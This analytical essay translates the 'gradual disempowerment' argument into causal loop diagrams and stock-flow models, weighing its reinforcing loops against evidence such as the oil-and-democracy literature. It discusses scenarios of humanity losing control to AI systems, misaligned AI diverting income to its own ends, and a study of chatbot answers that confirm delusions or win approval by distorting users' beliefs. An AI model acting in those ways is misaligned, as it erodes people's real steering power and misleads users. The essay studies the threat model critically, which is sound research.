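# Turning the gradual disempowerment argument into causal loop diagrams and stock-flow models

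## What does the argument claim, and what does it mean to model it?

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that step-by-step adoption of AI, without any takeover, could end human influence over the economy, culture and states. Human influence here means people's ability to steer what these systems produce, though a modeller has to choose exactly how to define it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Later that year, the machine-learning conference ICML published a version as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). General news outlets have since covered the idea, including CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

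The argument is almost entirely prose. System dynamics, the study of how feedback drives change over time, has two standard tools for making such prose more exact: the causal loop diagram and the stock-flow model. Both are simple enough to explain with a bank account.

### The six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors build their case from six claims. In paraphrase:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, which shape the collective future. At present these systems are fairly well aligned, meaning that they mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
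2. Two things keep them aligned. People act on them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and this dependence ties them to human wants without anyone having to intend it.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both holds weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did and so widen the gap.
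5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others. Economic power can buy influence over regulation, for example, and the regulation can then bring in more economic power.
6. If misalignment keeps growing, especially in several systems together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to sustain themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

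The fifth claim adds mutual reinforcement. The third and fourth claims already imply a decline in every domain where AI replaces people, but AI adoption drives each decline directly, whether or not the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Such a decline might still end badly, but it would continue only while adoption kept driving it. Under the fifth claim, a loss in one domain produces further losses elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues word this cautiously in the ICML abstract, writing that the distortions "may be mutually reinforcing" and that the process "could lead to" an effectively irreversible loss. They leave open how strong the reinforcement would have to be to make that loss follow.

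The other main verbal account, Kasirzadeh's slightly older *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller AI-induced disruptions weaken the resilience of economic, political and military systems until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. In the account by Kulveit and his co-authors, people may lose the ability to direct factories and ministries that still work very well, without any trigger or breakdown.

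### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram shows variables connected by arrows. Each variable has to be something that can rise or fall, but it need not be easy to measure. *Closing the Loop*, a chapter of an online textbook from James Madison University, gives the example of morale in a university department, since everyone understands what it would mean for morale to drop by half. "The state" can't rise or fall, so it has to be replaced with a quantity such as "human influence over the state". A surprising amount of the work in drawing a diagram is making replacements like this.

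Every arrow has a sign. A plus means that a rise in the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that it makes the effect lower. For example, interest has a plus link to a bank balance, but if the interest falls from $100 to $60, the balance still goes up, by $40 less than it otherwise would have.

Suppose the owner of the account spends more when the balance is high. The account then has two loops:

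- A higher balance earns more interest (plus), and more interest raises the balance (plus).
- A higher balance leads to more spending (plus), and more spending lowers the balance (minus).

The interest loop is reinforcing: it amplifies whatever change enters it. The spending loop is balancing: it counteracts the change. To tell which is which in a bigger diagram, one counts the minus signs around the loop. An even number makes the loop reinforcing and an odd number makes it balancing, because each minus flips the direction of the change and two flips cancel. Zero counts as even. (Anyone learning this online should be careful. Alberta CoLab's *Causal Loop Diagram*, a how-to page on a Government of Alberta site, has the rule the wrong way round, as the interest loop is enough to show.)

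A reinforcing loop amplifies a change in either direction, down as well as up. If a savings balance drops, it earns less interest, which leaves the balance lower than it would have been and cuts the interest again. The disempowerment argument depends on its loops running in this downward direction.

In these diagrams, two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a delay between the cause and its effect. For example, someone who reads their bank statement once a year will keep spending based on a balance they no longer have.

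### Stock-flow models

The diagram of the account cannot show whether the balance will rise or fall. That depends on whether the amplifying loop or the counteracting loop is stronger, and the diagram has only arrows and signs, not the numbers needed to compare them.

A stock-flow model contains them. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, here the balance, in dollars. A flow is the rate at which something fills or drains the stock, here interest and spending, in dollars per year. *Introduction to System Dynamics Modeling*, another chapter of the James Madison textbook, builds up the method from a bathtub with a tap and a drain to a population in which births and deaths are each a fixed fraction of the number of people alive, which is the same structure as an account with proportional interest and spending. The modeller has to give each stock a starting value and each flow an equation, and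 the units have to agree. For the account, the whole model is one line:

balance next year = balance this year + interest − spending

With interest at 10% of the balance, here are five versions of it, each run for three years.

| What the owner does | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 5% of the balance | $1,000 | $1,050.00 | $1,102.50 | $1,157.63 | Grows without limit |
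| Spends 15% of the balance | $1,000 | $950.00 | $902.50 | $857.38 | Shrinks towards zero |
| Spends a fixed $120 | $1,000 | $980.00 | $958.00 | $933.80 | Runs out in year 19 |
| Spends a fixed $120 | $1,300 | $1,310.00 | $1,321.00 | $1,333.10 | Grows without limit |
| Spends a fixed $120, pays in 20% of any shortfall below $1,000 | $1,000 | $980.00 | $962.00 | $945.80 | Settles at $800 |

The accounts that spend 5% and 15% have the same causal loop diagram, including the sign of every link, but their balances move in opposite directions because one link differs in strength.

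If spending is fixed, the arrow from balance to spending disappears and only the interest loop remains. The outcome then depends on the starting balance, even though the equation and interest rate stay the same. An owner with $1,200 earns exactly the $120 she spends. The account grows forever if she starts with more than that and empties if she starts with less.

The last row adds a recovery term, a flow that adds to the stock when it gets low. The account still loses a fifth of its value, but it stops falling at $800, where $80 of interest and a $40 top-up together cover the spending. The equations can also include a delay. If the owner bases each top-up on the balance a year earlier, the account holds $937.80 after three years instead of $945.80, but still settles at $800.

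"Interest feeds the account and spending drains it" is true of every row in the table. Someone who knew only that, and understood how compound interest works, could sincerely argue for any of these outcomes.

### From the prose to a model

*Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, restates the disempowerment argument. It claims that misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces misaligned economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which makes culture more misaligned still. As a diagram, this has four variables and four plus signs, so the loop is reinforcing. If the modeller instead tracks human influence over culture, politics and regulation, two of the links get minus signs (less influence over regulation means more adoption, and more adoption means less influence over culture). The loop is still reinforcing, because the number of minus signs is even.

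Drawing the loop also shows that it has no entry point, because a disturbance at any of the four variables would travel round to the other three. *Memetic Capture* describes culture as the "entry point" of the spiral. To give culture that role, the diagram would need an addition, such as an outside cause that acts on culture first or a stronger link out of it. The supporting evidence concerns recommendation algorithms and their effects on political discourse, elections and trust in institutions. It bears on the links from AI to culture and from culture to politics, but does little to support the two links that run through regulation.

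To write equations, a modeller would also need to know how much regulation changes when politics does, and over how many years. They would need the loop gain, which determines whether a change in culture comes back larger or shrinks with each trip round the loop. They would also need to know what voters, courts or firms do when they see the loss happening. The passage gives no strengths, starting values or recovery terms, so it could describe an account that empties or one that settles at $800.

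The original January 2025 paper is much the same. It includes a diagram of how the economy, culture and states interact, and an illustrative curve of wages, but its main text has no equation for mutual reinforcement, which would compute the loss of influence in one domain from the loss in another. Most arguments about society come without equations, and a position paper can reasonably draw attention to a danger before anyone knows how to quantify it. But without an equation, the step from "these things affect each other" to "the loss is effectively irreversible" rests on the reader's intuition about how such loops behave. The bank account example suggests that this intuition is a poor guide even with one stock and two flows.

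In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of follow-up projects, Raymond Douglas (2025) wrote that more formal work was on its way and asked whether anyone could build formal models of what he calls societal fundamentals, such as property rights, currency and human influence itself. He objects that many existing models take property rights as given. In stock-flow terms, they treat property rights as a constant, which nothing else in the model can change. Douglas expects that property rights won't, by default, hold up in a way that preserves human influence, so a model that reflects his view would have to treat them as a stock that can drain. Making them a constant may decide the result before the model runs. One commenter who engaged with the post in detail said they couldn't hold in mind a coherent model of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims.

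Kasirzadeh also names system dynamics simulation as a next step for her own account. She describes her figure of accumulating risk as purely illustrative, and its time axis has no units.

A modeller also has to draw a boundary. *Closing the Loop* advises modelling a problem and never a whole system, since otherwise there is no reason to leave anything out. Douglas concedes that the easiest way to present gradual disempowerment is to hold every other AI problem fixed and project this one forward, although he expects them all to play out at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different boundary assumption, using Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit's group as its two test cases. It argues that accounts of this type assume, openly or tacitly, that technological progress continues without interruption. In a model, that assumption would make AI capability an input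 that only rises. Running the same equations with capability levelling off or falling would be a fair test of the word "irreversible", because it would show whether human influence returns.

The question is therefore what assumptions must be added to the verbal argument for its conclusion to follow. Some will be harmless, but others will be substantive claims about the world, such as that the link from economic power to political power has some minimum strength, or that no recovery process works in time. The case for disempowerment is only as good as the case for these substantive claims.

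Data are unlikely to settle the matter quickly. The usual first check on a model is whether it reproduces the past, but *Closing the Loop* treats this as a minimal requirement, because models with very different structures can produce the same history. There is also less relevant history than usual to check against. Every economy and state on record has depended on human labour and thought, so no one has been able to measure what happens when that dependence ends.

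## Which variables and links does the text contain?

A stock-flow model needs at least one stock, and the obvious one for this argument is human influence. This can mean a share of total influence or an absolute level, and it can refer to all people together or to most people individually. These quantities can move in opposite directions in the same year, so choosing one to model already settles part of the argument.

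### Share or level

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment in each of its three domains. Roughly, disempowerment is relative when people's role in a system shrinks compared with AI's, even if the system still serves them well, and absolute when the system stops meeting their needs.

- In the economy, relatively disempowered people may be much richer than today and still have little say in what the economy does. In the absolute case they struggle to afford the basics.
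- In culture, the relative case is one where AI produces and shapes most of what people read, watch and believe. In the absolute case, culture has drifted so far that it harms the people living in it.
- A state whose citizens are relatively disempowered may go on providing for them, though they can no longer steer it. In the absolute case it neglects them or acts against them.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 60 of them. Suppose also that human consumption grows by 2% a year and total output by 10%, with the difference going to things that no person consumes, such as data centres that mostly serve other data centres.

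| Year | Total output | Human consumption | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 9 | 236 | 72 | 30% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 109 | 6% |

Each year the share falls by about 7% (a factor of 1.02/1.10), so it halves in a little over nine years. If the population stays the same size, people are 20% richer after nine years and 81% richer after thirty. Someone who tracks only the level would therefore see steady progress and miss that human influence, measured by the share, nearly vanishes.

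The share in this example falls without any outflow, because its denominator grows faster than its numerator. A modeller who draws human influence as a stock with an outflow labelled "erosion" has therefore added a mechanism that a falling share doesn't need. They may then look for ways to stop that outflow, when only the difference between the two growth rates matters.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. This could happen without the aristocrats losing any land.

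A falling share may not be bad. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett noted that groups commonly lose relative power as economies grow, and that people don't generally consider the decline of the aristocracy a bad thing. But the share can matter even while the level rises, because some goods are in fixed supply. If a tenant initially spends a fifth of her income on rent, her income grows by 2% a year, and rents rise by 10% a year in step with total output, rent will take her entire income after about 21 years. Her relative loss will then have become an absolute one. This happens only if AI-run firms want the same land she does, an assumption a model would have to state.

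*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic means of restoring it, possibly amid material prosperity. This definition requires two variables, influence and the means of restoring it, because people could have very little influence for a while and still have working institutions through which to regain it.

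### Whose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises an objection that depends heavily on whose influence the stock measures. The post argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue what the people it works for want) or end with a few people holding power. Its author, whom commenters call Tom, can imagine everyone losing power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

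He goes through the economy, culture and the state in turn. Wages may disappear, but by default humans will still own the machines and can have AI invest on their behalf. AI may supply most of culture, but people with money will still decide what there is demand for. Those who fall for harmful culture will also visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and he sees no reason they would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them it was about to happen.

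Imagine an island of 1,000 people with a total income of 100. Ten of them own all the capital and get 40 in profits, and the other 990 earn 60 in wages. AI then takes over all the work and triples the island's income. Assume that the profits all go to the ten owners and that nobody taxes them.

| Possible stock | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total human income | 100 | 300 |
| Share of income going to people | 100% | 100% |
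| Share of income going to the 990 | 60% | 0% |

If the stock is the total or the share held by all people together, there has been no disempowerment, and Tom is right that the story needs something more, such as misaligned AI diverting income to its own ends. If the stock is the share held by the 990, almost everyone on the island has lost everything, even though the AI did what its owners wanted. Tom accepts this, and finds the dynamics "much more convincing" when he imagines them disempowering most people while those who own capital and control AI stay powerful. He would call the result concentration of power, though he grants that the mechanism is new because nobody has to seize anything.

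So much of this disagreement is about which variable to put in the model. Some of it isn't, as the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* shows. Kulveit replied that formal power may stop translating into real power. Britain's tax authority descends from offices that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over what they collected and could spend the money, and today they still collect it in his name. A model that counts what people legally own would show no loss in a case like this. (Another commenter objected that English kings gave up their powers after a beheading and an overthrow, which looks more like a takeover than a slow leak.)

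A second author of the paper described how even the powerful might lose out without any misalignment. Someone could accept a deal that makes them rich for a hundred years, after which their AI can do anything with what they own. Others would then be under pressure to take similar deals to keep up. Tom replied that this still sounds like misalignment to him, since otherwise the person could hand over to an AI that represents their interests. The author disagreed, saying that people simply face trade-offs and choose selfish, short-term goals. The two disagree about the link from competition to the handover of control, and about whether aligned AI would break it, but neither reply changes the stock.

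Kulveit also objected to treating consumer demand as a safeguard. Economists often take people's preferences as given, but he argued that culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture helps shape what people will demand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People who could buy anything they wanted, but whose wants came from AI-made culture, would be good at achieving goals and poor at setting them. Spending power would measure only their ability to achieve goals. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, which is more or less what the island shows.

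The best single stock for the argument as intended is probably most people's real steering power, as a share of the total. It's also the hardest to measure.

### What could one measure?

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists candidate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. The economic indicators include labour's share of national income and the share of GDP that AI produces. For culture, one indicator is the share of widely consumed content that people still make. For the state, the paper suggests the complexity of laws, on the reasoning that people can't easily influence rules they can't understand.

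Each of these is a proxy for a different version of the stock. Labour's share is close to the island's third row, since it falls when owners gain at workers' expense, but it doesn't measure influence through ownership or voting. AI's share of GDP would need a new line in the national accounts, which currently record AI's earnings as the profits of whoever owns it. The share of content made by people measures supply, so it could collapse even if Tom is right that human audiences still decide what succeeds. Laws were getting longer well before AI could draft them. Sienicki and Sienicki have the same difficulty with the gap they define between AI capability and society's capacity to control it. They concede that neither has an agreed measure on a single scale, which makes the gap a conceptual shorthand.

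In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment in actual use by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the original paper. In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

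A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion, on a four-level scale from none to severe. For beliefs, "severe" means that the AI confirms a delusion or provides made-up information. A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. The larger model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because two raters picking among four levels at random would land within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

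Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 cases daily. With moderate cases included, the rate for any kind of distortion was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that the AI had written, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as a lower bound, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot.

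In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up than average. If a company trains its models on such approval, these ratings are some evidence for a plus link from user approval to disempowering answers.

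These numbers can't be used to measure the stock in the larger argument, though. Sharma and colleagues say a prisoner could still be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. By that definition, a whole population could get a perfect score after losing all influence over its economy and government. The researchers treat the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a more permanent and structural loss, and propose a link to it. They suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working without it, and that if the output of these human-AI teams reflects distorted values, economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people want. The study doesn't estimate how much drift a given rate of distorted conversations would produce, and its data couldn't provide that estimate.

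### Turning sentences into links

To turn a text into a diagram, a modeller typically does the following:

1. Mark every passage that claims one thing affects another.
2. Turn the cause and the effect into variables.
3. Give the arrow its sign.
4. Merge variables that differ only in wording.
5. Keep a record of the passage behind each arrow, so that someone else can check it.

Steps two and four involve the most judgement, but people can disagree at any step. One passage in *Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians who "ostensibly" make the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, while humans "nominally" keep sovereignty. Most coders would record a minus link from the use of AI in lawmaking to human influence over the state. The passage never quite states that link, so they would be inferring it from the two adverbs. Tom quotes the same passage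 in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* and comments that this all seems good if the AI is well aligned, because more competent advice could increase people's effective control, which would make the link a plus. Kulveit answered that it depends on whom the AI is aligned to, since an AI that serves the state as an institution could leave no human with real power, and one that serves the president personally would help turn a republic into a dictatorship.

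Two people can code the same text independently and then measure their agreement. If one finds 16 links and the other finds 14, with 10 in common, they have found 20 different links and agree on half of them. They would then compare the signs they gave the 10 shared links. A high score means only that the coders read the text similarly, not that the links are true. Written coding rules might raise the score. In 1999, the system dynamics researcher George Richardson suggested that the field compile principles for drawing causal maps from texts, but warned that coding rules would be difficult and controversial to create.

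Language models can now do some of this work. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of them in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* ("SD" stands for system dynamics). The researchers wrote sentences of the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", using made-up nouns so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The models had to identify the cause, effect and sign of each link. Of the 24 tests, 4 had a single link, 14 had one feedback loop and 6 had several overlapping loops.

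OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5-preview passed all 24 tests. Two versions of o3-mini passed 21 and 22, and the other seven models passed half or fewer. In each of the 14 tests GPT-4o failed, it found every link but gave a minus sign to links worded as "the less X, the fewer Y". These links should have a plus sign because X and Y change in the same direction.

That mistake matters more for this argument than for most, because the text describes almost everything as a decline. "States that need their citizens less will listen to them less" contains a plus link, although it sounds negative. Schoenberg and colleagues note that many students get the same convention wrong. One wrong sign would also turn a reinforcing loop into a balancing one in the diagram.

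In a second set of 18 tests, the researchers asked the models for diagrams of the American Revolution and of road rage, with requirements such as "at least 8 feedback loops". Of the 66 failures across all the models, 40 came from too few loops. These models are old, and I wouldn't treat sentences this easy as a hard test for newer ones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* contains few sentences of this form, which is the harder problem. A coder has to decide what "nominally" implies, and the nonsense-word tests don't assess that.

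### The links

The table codes the main causal claims that *Gradual Disempowerment* makes in its chapters on the three domains and on mutual reinforcement, and in its appendix on how the domains influence one another.

| Cause | Effect | Sign | How far the text goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | AI's share of work | + | Stated: competition pushes firms to adopt |
| AI's share of work | Wage income | − | Stated |
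| Wage income | Human influence over the economy | + | Stated: people steer production by what they buy |
| Lighter rules for AI than for human workers | AI's share of work | + | Stated |
| Expected automation of a career | Investment in human skills | − | Stated |
| Investment in human skills | AI's share of work | − | Implied |
| AI's share of cultural production | Human influence over culture | − | Stated |
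| Society's dependence on human labour | How well culture serves people | + | Stated: cultures that ruin their workers die out |
| AI's share of work | State's dependence on citizens | − | Stated: less of its revenue comes from their work |
| AI in administration and security | State's dependence on citizens | − | Stated: it needs fewer officials and soldiers |
| State's dependence on citizens | Human influence over the state | + | Stated |
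| AI's role in writing and applying law | Human influence over the state | − | Implied |
| Economic power | Human influence over the state | + or − | Conditional: lobbying, tax revenue |
| Economic power | Human influence over culture | + or − | Conditional: funding of media |
| Cultural power | Human influence over the economy | + or − | Conditional: what people want to buy and do |
| Cultural power | Human influence over the state | + or − | Conditional: votes, legitimacy |
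| State power | Human influence over the economy | + or − | Conditional: regulation, taxes |
| State power | Human influence over culture | + or − | Conditional: schooling, censorship |

The text states ten of these 18 links outright and implies two more. All twelve have a definite sign, and all but a few describe how AI weakens people's influence within one domain. The other six are the couplings, which carry a loss of influence from one domain to another. The claim of mutual reinforcement depends on these six, and the text gives none of them a fixed sign.

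Some of the definite signs depend on the choice of stock. More work for AI means lower wages, but on Tom's account it also means higher total human income, because the owners gain more than the workers lose. If the stock were "all human income" instead of "wage income", the minus in the second row would become a plus.

The row on how well culture serves people also requires a judgement, because the text switches freely between people's influence over a system and the system's alignment with what they want. A culture could suit people very well without their having any say in it. Merging the two variables simplifies the diagram but assumes that losing influence always means worse outcomes.

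### When the sign depends on something else

Kulveit and his co-authors note that people often use one system to correct another, for instance by having the state regulate the economy. But they describe the influence between systems as "agnostic to human values". A state with more power over culture could use it to fund schools and protect independent broadcasters, or to run censorship and propaganda. Whether more state power raises or lowers human influence over culture therefore depends on how well aligned the state already is.

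The simplest way to show this in a diagram is to put a question mark on the arrow, but then the modeller can't classify any loop that runs through it as reinforcing or balancing. The modeller can also split the arrow into a plus path through schools and broadcasters and a minus path through censorship. Each path then has a clear sign, but the diagram doesn't show which one is stronger.

A stock-flow model can go further and make the state's alignment a variable in its own right:

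yearly change in human influence over culture = k × P × (A − 0.5)

P is the state's power over culture, and A is its alignment, from 0 to 1. The constant k sets the overall strength, and 0.5 is an assumed break-even point at which the state's good and bad effects on culture cancel. With k at 0.1, the equation gives:

| State's power over culture | Alignment 0.8 | Alignment 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
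| 20 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Doubling the state's power increases people's influence over culture when alignment is 0.8 and reduces it when alignment is 0.3, so the link from power to influence has no fixed sign. The link from alignment to influence is positive at either level of power, and power determines only how strong it is.

This suggests that the coupling is better drawn as an arrow from human influence over the state, rather than from state power, with a plus sign and with state power setting its strength. The same change works for the other five couplings. It assumes that a state's alignment rises and falls with people's influence over it. Tom would presumably reject that assumption for a government run by well-aligned AI, which might serve people faithfully even if they didn't steer it.

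Plus signs on the couplings mean that influence in one domain supports influence in the others, and a loss in one weakens the others. In the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom asked why the three domains wouldn't keep one another good, given that they start out good. The author who had described the hundred-year deal agreed that culture and the economy are tightly coupled, but saw no reason why both couldn't go wrong together. Both are describing the same plus link, but they disagree about whether AI will push on it hard enough, and in which direction.

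## Which loops have to reinforce?

A loss of influence can spread from one domain to another through couplings marked with a plus sign, but it grows only if the links form a closed loop back to where it began. A modeller can find five such loops in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though in some of them the text only hints at a link.

| Loop | Chain of links | Minus links | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
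| Lobbying | AI firms' wealth → (+) political and media spending → (+) policy and opinion that favour automation → (+) AI's share of work → (+) AI firms' wealth | 0 | From policy to AI's share of work |
| Skills | Expected automation → (−) investment in human skills → (−) AI's share of work → (+) expected automation | 2 | From human skills to AI's share of work |
| Revenue | AI's share of state revenue → (−) state's dependence on citizens → (+) citizens' influence over the state → (+) protection of human roles → (−) AI's share of work → (+) AI's share of state revenue | 2 | From citizens' influence to protection of human roles |
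| Coordination | AI's share of culture → (−) people's ability to coordinate → (+) their political influence → (+) limits on AI in culture → (−) AI's share of culture | 2 | From AI's share of culture to ability to coordinate |
| Abstention | AI use in culture → (+) cost of abstaining → (+) AI use in culture | 0 | From AI use to cost of abstaining |

Each loop has an even number of minus links, so all five are reinforcing. But if any link is doubtful, so is the whole loop. The diagrams also omit anything that counteracts the loops. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes gradual accounts for this, arguing that they contain only feedback that worsens the risk.

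### Money, policy and opinion

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the lobbying loop more fully than the other four. Companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence laws and public opinion, the new laws and attitudes let them replace more workers, and their profits rise again. The paper's historical precedent is the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both governments and public attitudes. AI companies may be able to sway public opinion more easily, since companies that invest heavily in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

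AI companies and their investors already spend money on US politics. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on AI safety. But in February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The effect of this money on policy therefore depends partly on which AI companies get rich.

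Spending doesn't always get an industry the policy it wants, either. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the AI industry had wanted the ban.

Even a successful campaign might do little for automation. Bores's bill was about safety plans for the largest AI developers, and defeating it wouldn't make replacing claims staff any cheaper for an insurance company. The rules on employing people matter more here. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. If AI companies' political spending keeps that gap open, the loop closes. Their spending on safety laws is weaker evidence for the loop than its size suggests.

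AI companies can also get richer without political help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI brings in more money, the money pays for more computing power, and the computing power makes AI more capable. The paper applies this loop to a whole economy and to a single AI company, and treats the company version as obviously under way. The loop doesn't include human influence as a variable. An AI company's wealth and political spending could therefore rise together for years without the spending adding anything to the wealth. To support the lobbying loop, researchers would need to find automation that happened because of a policy the companies had paid for.

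### Skills that people stop learning

Suppose a course in translation costs $60,000 and raises a student's earnings by $10,000 a year. If she expects to work for 30 years, she comes out $240,000 ahead. If she expects AI to take over the work after five years, she would lose $10,000, so she studies something else. When enough students make the same choice, translators become scarce and clients turn to AI sooner. Next year's students then expect an even shorter career.

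*Gradual Disempowerment* calls this anticipatory disinvestment and describes it as self-reinforcing. It also applies to employers, who have less reason to train staff for tasks that AI may soon do and more reason to spend the money on AI.

This loop can start before AI has replaced anyone, because it depends on expectations. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises Kulveit's group for neglecting how people interpret AI. It gives the example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a bank fails because customers expect it to and withdraw their savings. Anticipatory disinvestment has much the same structure, so the criticism is a little unfair here.

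A bank run can destroy a sound bank, but pessimistic students can't make AI better at translating. If the AI turns out to be poor, the shortage of translators raises their pay and makes translation courses attractive again. A shortage of human skills speeds up automation only where AI can already nearly do the job, so the strength of this link depends on AI capability. A modeller who gives the link a constant strength will overestimate automation in jobs that AI does badly.

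### States that live on AI revenue

The revenue loop begins with taxes. As AI does more of the work, a government collects more from AI profits and less from wages. It then has less to lose by neglecting its citizens' education or ignoring their votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the argument explicitly up to this point.

The link from citizens' lost influence back to more automation is less clear. It holds only if citizens who still have influence use it to protect human roles, and they may not want to. Voters may prefer an AI that renews a passport in a minute to an official who takes three weeks. If so, a government that ignores them won't automate passport offices any faster than one that follows their wishes, and the loop breaks at this link.

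For the outward half of the loop, the usual comparison is with rentier states, which are funded largely by payments for oil or other resources instead of taxes on their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes this comparison and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The mistake matters because a government with oil money can pay its citizens well and still give them no say. Those citizens would be relatively but not absolutely disempowered, in the terms used earlier.

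### What oil did to democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested oil's effect on democracy using 2,183 country-year observations from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the earlier democracy score and worldwide changes from year to year.

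A one-standard-deviation increase in oil exports was associated with a loss of 0.49 points. For a state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, the predicted loss was 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect. Food and other farm exports didn't, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings the state little direct revenue.

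Two of Ross's results bear on the revenue loop. He added a measure of the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. A higher share went with more democracy, and including the measure reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. The link through taxation may therefore account for about a sixth of the effect, and the rest must come through other routes. Ross considers several, including patronage spending, better-funded security forces and the lack of the social changes that usually come with economic growth.

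Ross also found that oil had a weaker antidemocratic effect in richer countries. He calculated that a country of 20 million people with no oil exports and an initial income of $800 per person would lose 0.93 points of democracy if it began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. With an initial income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16. Ross notes that large discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. If large AI revenues arrive first in rich democracies, they will arrive where the oil effect was weakest.

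Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that findings like these come from comparing countries that differ in too many ways. For example, weakness in the rest of its economy may both make a country rely on oil and keep it authoritarian. They built datasets going back as far as 1800 and used country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past, so that permanent differences between countries can't produce the result. They found no evidence that oil hindered democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states separately, and judged that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have done harm in eight. Ross himself reports in a footnote that oil was no longer significant when he used fixed effects.

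In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with Haber and Menaldo's data and fixed-effects model, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They too found no strong evidence of a resource curse before then, but they found that oil strongly inhibited democratisation afterwards. After 1980, countries with less than $100 of oil income per person became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with $100 or more. When they raised the threshold to $500, the difference was fivefold.

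They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo read the 53 cases. Many oil states did become more democratic, but states without oil democratized further and faster in the same period, so assessing the effect of oil requires comparing the two groups.

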